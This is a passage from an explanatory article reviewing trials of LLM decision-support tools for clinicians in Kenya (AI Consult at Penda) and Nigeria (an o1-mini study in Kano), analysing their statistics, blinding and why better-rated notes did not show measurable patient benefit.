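The left-in-red rate is itself a proxy objective. An officer can clear an alert by treating the patient differently, but sometimes also by adding a sentence to the notes. The rate was informative, since treatment errors were more common in records that ended in red than in those that ended in green (68 against 34 per cent). It is less certain that the rate stays informative once officers know that managers rank them by it.

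The study's safety reports included two deaths that Korom and colleagues consider potentially preventable. A young adult with chest pain saw an officer who didn't have the tool, and the tool's hidden log contained several red alerts recommending closer checks. An infant with a low oxygen level saw an officer who had the tool, and the alerts recommended oxygen. It is unclear whether the officer saw them, because red alerts weren't yet appearing reliably. These cases are a good argument for making alerts visible but weaker evidence that the tool saves lives, since 45 to 50 per cent of visits without visible alerts triggered a red alert at the first check.

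### The randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients did better when clinicians had AI Consult. The study randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have the tool and 51 to work without it between April and July 2025. The main analysis covers 9,347 patients in all 16 clinics.

The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported problems without knowing who had the tool.

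| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 | 94 |
| Share | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of patients without one. The raw odds ratio is therefore

(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) = 1.08

which is slightly worse with the tool. But the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, or 23 per cent lower odds with the tool, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08 (p = 0.13).

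The two figures can point in opposite directions because patients were unevenly spread across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while Pipeline contributed 90 with it and 585 without. The patient numbers below are real, but the failure rates are invented:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 3% of 1,088 | 4% of 401 |
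| Pipeline | 0.75% of 90 | 1% of 585 |
| Both clinics | 2.8% of 1,178 | 2.2% of 986 |

In this example, the tool prevents a quarter of failures in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients treated with it come from the clinic where failures are common. The trial's adjusted analysis accounts for such differences between clinics and between officers, so one busy officer with many failures affects the result less than in the raw totals.

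The adjusted ratio is the better estimate, but neither figure shows a difference. The raw gap between the groups is eight failures. If the 196 failures were split at random between two equal groups, a gap of 14 or more would occur about a third of the time. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore belongs in the grade of no measured benefit, although a small benefit is still possible and a large one is unlikely.

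### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8 per cent of cases, neutral in 4.0 per cent, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2 per cent. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The panel considered their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6 per cent of cases.

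Officers completely disregarded the alerts' advice in only 232 cases, so they had followed it at least in part in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions. Usually, the officer probably fixed one problem but left another, for example by adding a diagnosis without ordering the test that went with it.

The panel may also have judged officers too harshly, because it worked from records. An officer may not have written down that a patient refused a test or couldn't pay for it. In the 2025 study, one officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient vomited everything. A doctor on site, as in the Kano study described in the next section, can check the patient as well as the notes.

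OpenAI argued in 2025 that the model's performance was no longer the limiting factor. The panel's ratings partly support this, since most of the advice was sound and officers often didn't act on all of it. A newer LLM would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but it wouldn't by itself change what officers do with a correct alert.

### Why better records may not make patients measurably healthier

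Many people who visit a clinic recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 57 per cent of visits without the tool, but only 4.3 per cent of the patients who answered the phone weren't feeling better. Most of those errors probably made no difference that a patient would notice within eight days.

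These numbers give a rough idea of how much benefit to expect. Suppose that treatment errors cause all treatment failures, and that the tool prevents 12.7 per cent of both. Failures would fall from 20 to about 17.5 per 1,000 patients. The number of patients that a trial needs in each group is approximately

n = 1.5 × 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and the 1.5 allows for the fact that patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. With a failure rate of 2 per cent without the tool:

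| Failure rate with the tool | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6,900 |
| 1.5% | 32,000 |
| 1.75% | 139,000 |

Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior researcher, told NPR that a trial would need 139,000 patients, which happens to match the last row. The two Penda studies don't contradict each other, because a trial of 9,347 patients would usually miss a benefit of the size the record review suggests.

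Agweyu and colleagues assumed in their plan that the failure rate without AI Consult would be 2 per cent, which is what they found. Their assumption that the tool would halve this rate proved too optimistic. They say that failures were rarer than they had expected, but this doesn't match their plan.

They also suggest that Penda's care was already too good to improve much. Penda audits its officers regularly, and earlier automatic reminders and other quality work had helped raise adherence to national guidelines from 40 to over 90 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with treatment errors in more than half of visits, unless many of those errors were minor. A worse-run clinic might gain more from AI Consult, but it would be less likely to have electronic records, a fast connection and staff to coach officers.

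A more convincing explanation is that officers only partly heeded the alerts. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, and in the early weeks of 2025 the alerts had achieved little without encouragement. The two groups may also have been more alike because officers in the control group had learned from the first version of the tool, which all 16 clinics had used in 2024, or from colleagues who had the new one.

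The follow-up was too short to show the benefit of treating anaemia or high blood pressure. But a longer one would show a benefit only if officers found or treated more of these conditions when they had the tool. There was no sign of this for high blood pressure, which officers newly diagnosed in 4.7 per cent of adults when they had the tool and 5.5 per cent when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

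Part of the improvement in the records may have been in how officers described their care rather than in the care itself. The panel rated the notes from 2,000 of the trial's visits, and with the tool the odds of a better rating were 74 per cent higher for diagnosis and 71 per cent higher for the treatment plan. But the trial found no clear improvement in the particular decisions it examined. Among feverish patients, for example, officers made the right choice about whether to give antibiotics for 42 per cent with the tool and 46 per cent without it. This group included only 315 people, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement.

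Costs are an exception. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while the LLM cost 4 cents per patient. The researchers looked at spending only after the trial, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software.

### How much the trial shows about safety

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that AI Consult was safe and that any benefit is probably modest. Mateen calls the result "reassuring but also sobering" and expects the tool to have an important incremental effect. The case for safety is reasonable because most of the reviewed advice was sound, officers could reject the rest, and independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious events, which included six deaths, to the tool.

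The study could not determine whether the tool changed the risk of rare harms. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it died or went to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have prevented most of these events or nearly doubled them. The researchers warn against treating the lack of a visible difference as evidence of equal safety.

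Finding no harm in the trial wouldn't rule out rare harm. If an event doesn't occur among n patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. With 4,693 patients, that is roughly one in 1,560, or about 250 people a year at Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or referral on arrival, for whom both good and bad advice could matter most.

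Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so whoever runs the tool is responsible for finding rare harms. Penda has better feedback channels than most, since it phones patients after their visits, lets any employee file a safety report and keeps every alert with the final record. Mateen is working to bring the tool to health systems in other countries. A clinic that installed it without similar follow-up would see its officers' notes improve but could easily miss a patient harmed by bad advice.

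## A second opinion for health workers in Kano, Nigeria

At Penda, physicians judged most of the officers' decisions from written records, so they could not always tell better care from better notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in Kano by having a doctor examine every patient too. The study tested an LLM that comments on health workers' care plans. The workers liked its advice, and academic doctors who reviewed the notes preferred the plans written with its help. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

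The study took place in two private clinics owned by EHA Clinics. The participants were community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and training in outreach, maternal care and basic treatment. They normally work under a nurse or doctor, but in understaffed public clinics they can be the main person treating patients.

### Two plans and a doctor for every patient

1. The health worker saw the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests, medicines and advice. A medicine could depend on a test, for example malaria tablets only after a positive result.
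2. The clinic's software sent the notes and plan to the LLM, which returned its comments while the patient was still there.
3. The worker revised the plan or left it alone.
4. A doctor saw the patient separately, ordered any tests and gave the treatment.
5. Research staff offered patients with relevant symptoms extra tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection. The results came after the patient had left, so they couldn't affect which tests the doctor ordered.
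6. Usually that evening or the next day, the doctor looked at all the results and rated the worker's two plans, labelled A and B, without being told which one the LLM had influenced.

The AI's advice did not affect any patient's treatment, because the workers only wrote plans and the doctor chose the care. This made the study safe, but it could not show whether the advice would have made patients healthier.

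Comparing two plans for the same patient is much more precise than comparing different patients, as the Penda trial had to do, because both plans involve the same illness and the same health worker.

The trial used o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024, according to its registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck 2025). The model was instructed to give short, practical advice, recommend tests only when they were critical, and remember that patients rarely come back for a second visit.

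The full sample is 660 visits between 30 January and 26 May 2025, with 21 health workers and eight doctors. Until 25 February, a software error labelled the original plan "A" every time, so doctors always read it first. The researchers discarded the doctors' ratings from those weeks, which left 491 visits. They kept all 660 for comparisons that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as test results.

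The error mattered because doctors judged whichever plan they read first more harshly. In the correctly randomized visits, they found a mistake in the first plan 2.7 percentage points more often than in the second. The LLM's help reduced mistakes by 0.9 points. If the original plan had always come first, the apparent reduction would have been 0.9 + 2.7 = 3.6 points, or four times as large.

### Four judgements of the same advice

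| Who or what judged it | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers | 642 visits | Said it helped them give better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic doctors, from the notes | 59 patients | Share of plans with an error fell by 15.8 points |
| Doctors who had examined the patient | 450 patients | Share of plans with an error fell by 0.9 points, which could be chance |
| Laboratory tests | 354 to 575 patients per condition | Fewer needless malaria tests, more needless tests for the other two conditions, no significant rise in detection |

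After reading the LLM's advice, the workers changed the medicines in 54 per cent of plans, the diagnosis in 41 per cent and the tests in 33 per cent. They reported an LLM error in only 0.5 per cent of visits, or about three times in all. Yet when they left the study, ten of the 18 who answered the question said that the LLM had made errors. Reporting an error during a visit meant writing an explanation, which probably discouraged reports. A clinic that relied on these reports for feedback would have thought that the LLM hardly ever made errors.

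The doctors on site found a mistake in 64 per cent of the original plans, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The confidence interval for the LLM's effect runs from 4.0 percentage points fewer plans with a mistake to 2.2 points more, which rules out a large improvement. The doctors found that the share of plans lacking a necessary medicine fell slightly with the LLM's help, from 38.3 to 35.8 per cent, and the share lacking care instructions fell from 41.1 to 38.9 per cent. But tests that they considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. They judged the two plans equally harmful in 51 per cent of cases, the assisted plan less harmful in about 26 per cent, and the original less harmful in about 23 per cent.

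The doctors also estimated how much healthy time each patient would lose under the health worker's plan compared with the doctor's own. As a guide, the researchers calculated the loss from typical mistakes, from five hours for giving a child an unnecessary antibiotic to 28 years for failing to give the right antibiotic to a child in septic shock. With the LLM, the average loss fell by about six days, but the confidence interval runs from a 35-day decrease to a 23-day increase. A few potentially fatal mistakes dominate an average like this, so 450 patients are too few to estimate it well.

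Blinding was imperfect. When doctors guessed which plan was AI-assisted, they were right 58 per cent of the time, and they gave higher ratings to the plan they believed was assisted. They may have favoured AI, or they may have assumed that the better plan was the assisted one. Either way, prejudice against AI does not explain the disappointing result.

### What the laboratory tests found

The test results don't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. The table gives the number of tests planned for patients who turned out to have each condition, with tests planned for patients who did not have it in brackets:

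| | Patients with the condition | Original plan | Assisted plan | Doctor's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 of 575 | 13 (300) | 12 (278) | 9 (129) |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 of 354 | 2 (25) | 3 (38) | 3 (11) |
| Anaemia | 49 of 449 | 4 (37) | 5 (60) | 4 (16) |

The workers would have tested 19 of the 79 cases under their original plans and 20 under the assisted plans. The LLM led the workers to order fewer malaria tests, which was sensible in the dry season, when malaria is rare. It also led them to order more of the other tests, but rarely for the right people.

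The one malaria case that dropped out did so because of a human mistake. The LLM had advised the worker to confirm a positive malaria test before treating, but the worker deleted the test and kept the medicine.

Abaluck and colleagues take the anaemia results as a sign that the LLM chose patients badly, because the extra tests found anaemia less often than testing every eligible patient did. The numbers are too small to be sure. Of the 24 extra tests with a known result, one was positive. A random sample of 24 patients from a group in which 11 per cent were anaemic would include at most one case about a quarter of the time.

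Extra tests can also be worth their price. The assisted plans included 15 more urine tests and found one more infection. At 50 US cents a test, that infection cost $7.50 to find, not counting the patients' time. But finding a condition helps only if the right treatment follows, and the share of wrong treatment decisions for the three conditions fell only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.0 per cent.

### How good notes can mislead a reviewer

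A reviewer who has only the notes can check whether the plan fits them, but not whether they leave out something important. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 41-year-old woman who reports a headache that began the day before. She doesn't mention that it was the worst of her life and peaked within seconds, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. The model doesn't ask. It suggests a tension headache or migraine as likely causes and recommends routine follow-up, which fits all the information it was given.

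An LLM that comments on notes lacks the same information as a person who reviews only those notes, so its changes can seem better to the reviewer than they are. Suppose that 40 of 100 plans contain a mistake that is visible in the notes. The LLM's comments lead the worker to fix ten of them, but in eight other plans the worker replaces a suitable treatment with one that fits the incomplete notes better. A reviewer of the notes would count 30 mistakes instead of 40, while a doctor who had examined the patients would also find the eight new ones.

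This probably happened to some extent in Kano, but it can't be the whole explanation. Three academic doctors from a university and a teaching hospital in the city reviewed the notes of 59 patients, with two doctors reviewing each patient's notes. They also saw the on-site doctor's notes and all the test results, so they could notice some of what the worker had left out. Reviewers who see only the worker's notes would be easier to mislead.

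The researchers chose these 59 patients because the on-site doctors had seen serious harm in the original plan or a big difference between the two plans. The on-site doctors found mistakes in 93 per cent of these patients' original plans, while the academics found them in only 63 per cent. Some of that gap comes from how the patients were chosen, since a case was more likely to be included if the on-site doctor happened to judge it harshly.

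The two groups also disagreed about how much the LLM had helped. The academics found that the share of plans with a mistake fell by 15.8 percentage points after its advice, while the on-site doctors found a fall of 3.6 points for the same patients. With so few patients, this 12-point difference could be chance, since its margin of error is about 13 points if the two sets of ratings are independent. The disagreement over which plan was less harmful is harder to attribute to chance. The academics favoured the assisted plan by 25 points and the on-site doctors favoured the original by 7, a difference of 33 points with a margin of error of about 27.

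Much of the disagreement seems to have been about high blood pressure. Workers often acted on it because of the LLM, and the academics thought this more valuable than the on-site doctors did. Under its prompt, the LLM was supposed to address high blood pressure only if there were signs of severe heart disease. But the example reply that the researchers published included advice to recheck and treat the blood pressure of a patient with a painful leg, and a warning that naproxen, the painkiller in the plan, could raise it further.

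That seems good advice, and the academics may have known more about long-term risks. But treatment for high blood pressure works only if the patient keeps taking the tablets, perhaps for life, and patients at these clinics rarely return. A doctor who had just spoken to the patient may have had good reason to expect little from a prescription. Nobody followed the patients to find out who was right, so the study shows that the two ways of judging care can give very different results, but not that the reviewers of notes were wrong.

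*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries*, another Nigerian study, found that ChatGPT made health workers' answers to patients' questions more accurate and empathetic. That finding rests on reviewers' ratings of the answers, a weakness the Kano study was designed to avoid. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult also found better-rated notes but no measured benefit for patients.

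### Giving the LLM the doctor's account

After the visits, the researchers tested whether missing information was the main problem, in which case better notes should lead to much better advice. They replaced the worker's account of the symptoms and examination with the doctor's, kept the worker's diagnosis and plan, and ran the same LLM again. They then used another model, GPT-5, to judge whether each recommendation would bring the worker's plan closer to the doctor's.

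The improvement was almost entirely in recommendations about tests:

| Recommendations per patient | With the worker's account | With the doctor's account |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, closer to the doctor's plan | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tests, further from it | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Medicines, closer | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Medicines, further | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The changes for medicines could be due to chance. For tests and medicines together, the number of good recommendations minus bad ones rose by about 0.21 per patient. The average worker's plan included 1.7 medicines that weren't in the doctor's plan and left out 1.1 that were. So even a worker who followed every recommendation would have closed only a small part of the gap with the doctor's plan.

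Incomplete notes explain some of the bad advice, but most of it remained when a doctor wrote the notes. The doctors' notes may also have been incomplete, since a doctor can treat someone without writing down everything she has noticed. Or the LLM may have drawn different conclusions from the same facts, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

LLMs do much better on written cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a Rwandan study in which leading models beat local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. The models scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower when the cases were in Kinyarwanda, but still outscored the clinicians. These models were probably stronger than o1-mini, so the difference between written cases and real patients doesn't fully explain the contrast with Kano.

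An LLM could make up for thin notes by telling the worker what to ask. Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work for Atman Labs, argue that current models seldom do this. They cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the models had only a fifth of the patient's history, they flagged that they couldn't yet decide in 13.8 per cent of cases, compared with 5.2 per cent when they had all of it. In Kano, however, the LLM suggested about 1.2 changes to the history or examination per patient. Judging by their notes, the workers followed only 22 per cent of these suggestions. The true share may be higher, because a worker who asked the question and learned nothing new might not have written it down.

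### Health workers as a filter

Developers of decision support often argue that mistakes in the advice do little harm because a human decides what to accept. The Kano workers had been told that the LLM could be wrong and to adopt only what they agreed with. It recommended an average of 3.75 changes per patient. Of these, 53 per cent would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's, 35 per cent would have taken it further away, and the rest had no clear direction.

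The workers followed 34 per cent of the recommendations, and 58 per cent of those they followed were helpful in this sense. If they had chosen at random, it would have been 53 per cent. Dividing the published counts gives the rates for each type:

| Type of recommendation | Followed if it led closer to the doctor's plan | Followed if it led further away |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 52% | 35% |
| Tests | 48% | 45% |
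| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All, including history and examination | 37% | 34% |

Workers were fairly good at judging advice to patients, such as what to drink or when to come back. They had some success judging advice about medicines and almost none with tests. This makes sense if people can judge only what they already understand. An LLM is most useful to a worker when she lacks the knowledge herself, which is also when she is least able to tell whether it is right.

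The effect of a human filter follows from a simple rule:

odds that an accepted recommendation is helpful = odds that any recommendation is helpful × (share of helpful ones accepted / share of the others accepted)

In Kano, the odds that an accepted recommendation was helpful were (53/47) × (37/30), or about 1.4, which is equivalent to 58 per cent. For 90 per cent of accepted recommendations to be helpful, the odds would have to be 9, so workers would have to accept helpful recommendations at eight times the rate of the others. The actual ratio was about 1.2.

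The workers' choices reduced the bad advice, but they reduced the good advice nearly as much. If each recommendation counts equally, accepting all of them would have brought the plans closer to the doctors' plans than the workers' choices did. Accepting everything could still be more harmful, because one dangerous medicine can outweigh several useful tips. But a clinic can't treat a worker's approval as a safety check without first measuring how well she chooses.

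More training may not solve this. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 licensed physicians on skin conditions, without telling them beforehand that some of the model's answers were wrong. The physicians became more accurate with the model but also relied on it when they shouldn't have.

A clinic could rely less on the worker by having software block recommendations that break the clinic's rules, such as a typhoid test for a patient who has had a fever for only one day. It could also send risky medication changes to a doctor. EHA's community clinic already has a doctor available by phone or video at all times. Both measures would help only with mistakes that somebody can recognize from the notes.

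### How far the results apply

The doctors' plans are an imperfect standard. The doctors planned a test for only 16 of the 79 cases in the laboratory results, fewer than the workers did, though they also ordered far fewer needless tests. If the LLM recommended testing one of the other 63, the recommendation was right, but the measure counted it against the LLM because it departed from the doctor's plan. This probably didn't happen often, since 36 of the 38 extra anaemia and urine tests with a known result were negative.

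The counts of recommendations are also uncertain because an LLM did the counting. The September 2025 slides for *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) gave a preliminary figure of 2.8 recommendations per patient. The later figure, for the same number of patients, was 3.75. In both counts, more recommendations led towards the doctor's plan than away from it.

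Sautmann and colleagues also point out that EHA's workers are better trained than average. Less-trained workers might gain more from the LLM but be even worse at rejecting its mistakes. EHA's workers also knew that nobody would carry out their plans, which could have made them more willing to try the LLM's suggestions. The patients were unusual too, because in 77 per cent of visits the worker would normally have referred the patient to a doctor.

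The tool was a prototype that commented once on each plan, and the worker couldn't ask it questions. It also used a model that was several months old when the study began. A current model would probably give better advice, and a tool that could converse with the worker might collect more information about the patient.

In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such tools are "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. The alternative they have in mind is posting more doctors to public clinics, and an earlier randomized trial in Nigeria found that adding one doctor to a clinic improved both care and patients' health. But a doctor costs far more than an LLM, so even a small benefit could justify the software, and a study of two clinics and one old model can't rule out a benefit of that size.

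No replication or detailed published reply seems to have appeared yet. The closest newer project is PATH's *CHEWA*, an evaluation meant to measure how a voice assistant for the same kind of Nigerian health worker affects their decisions and patient safety.
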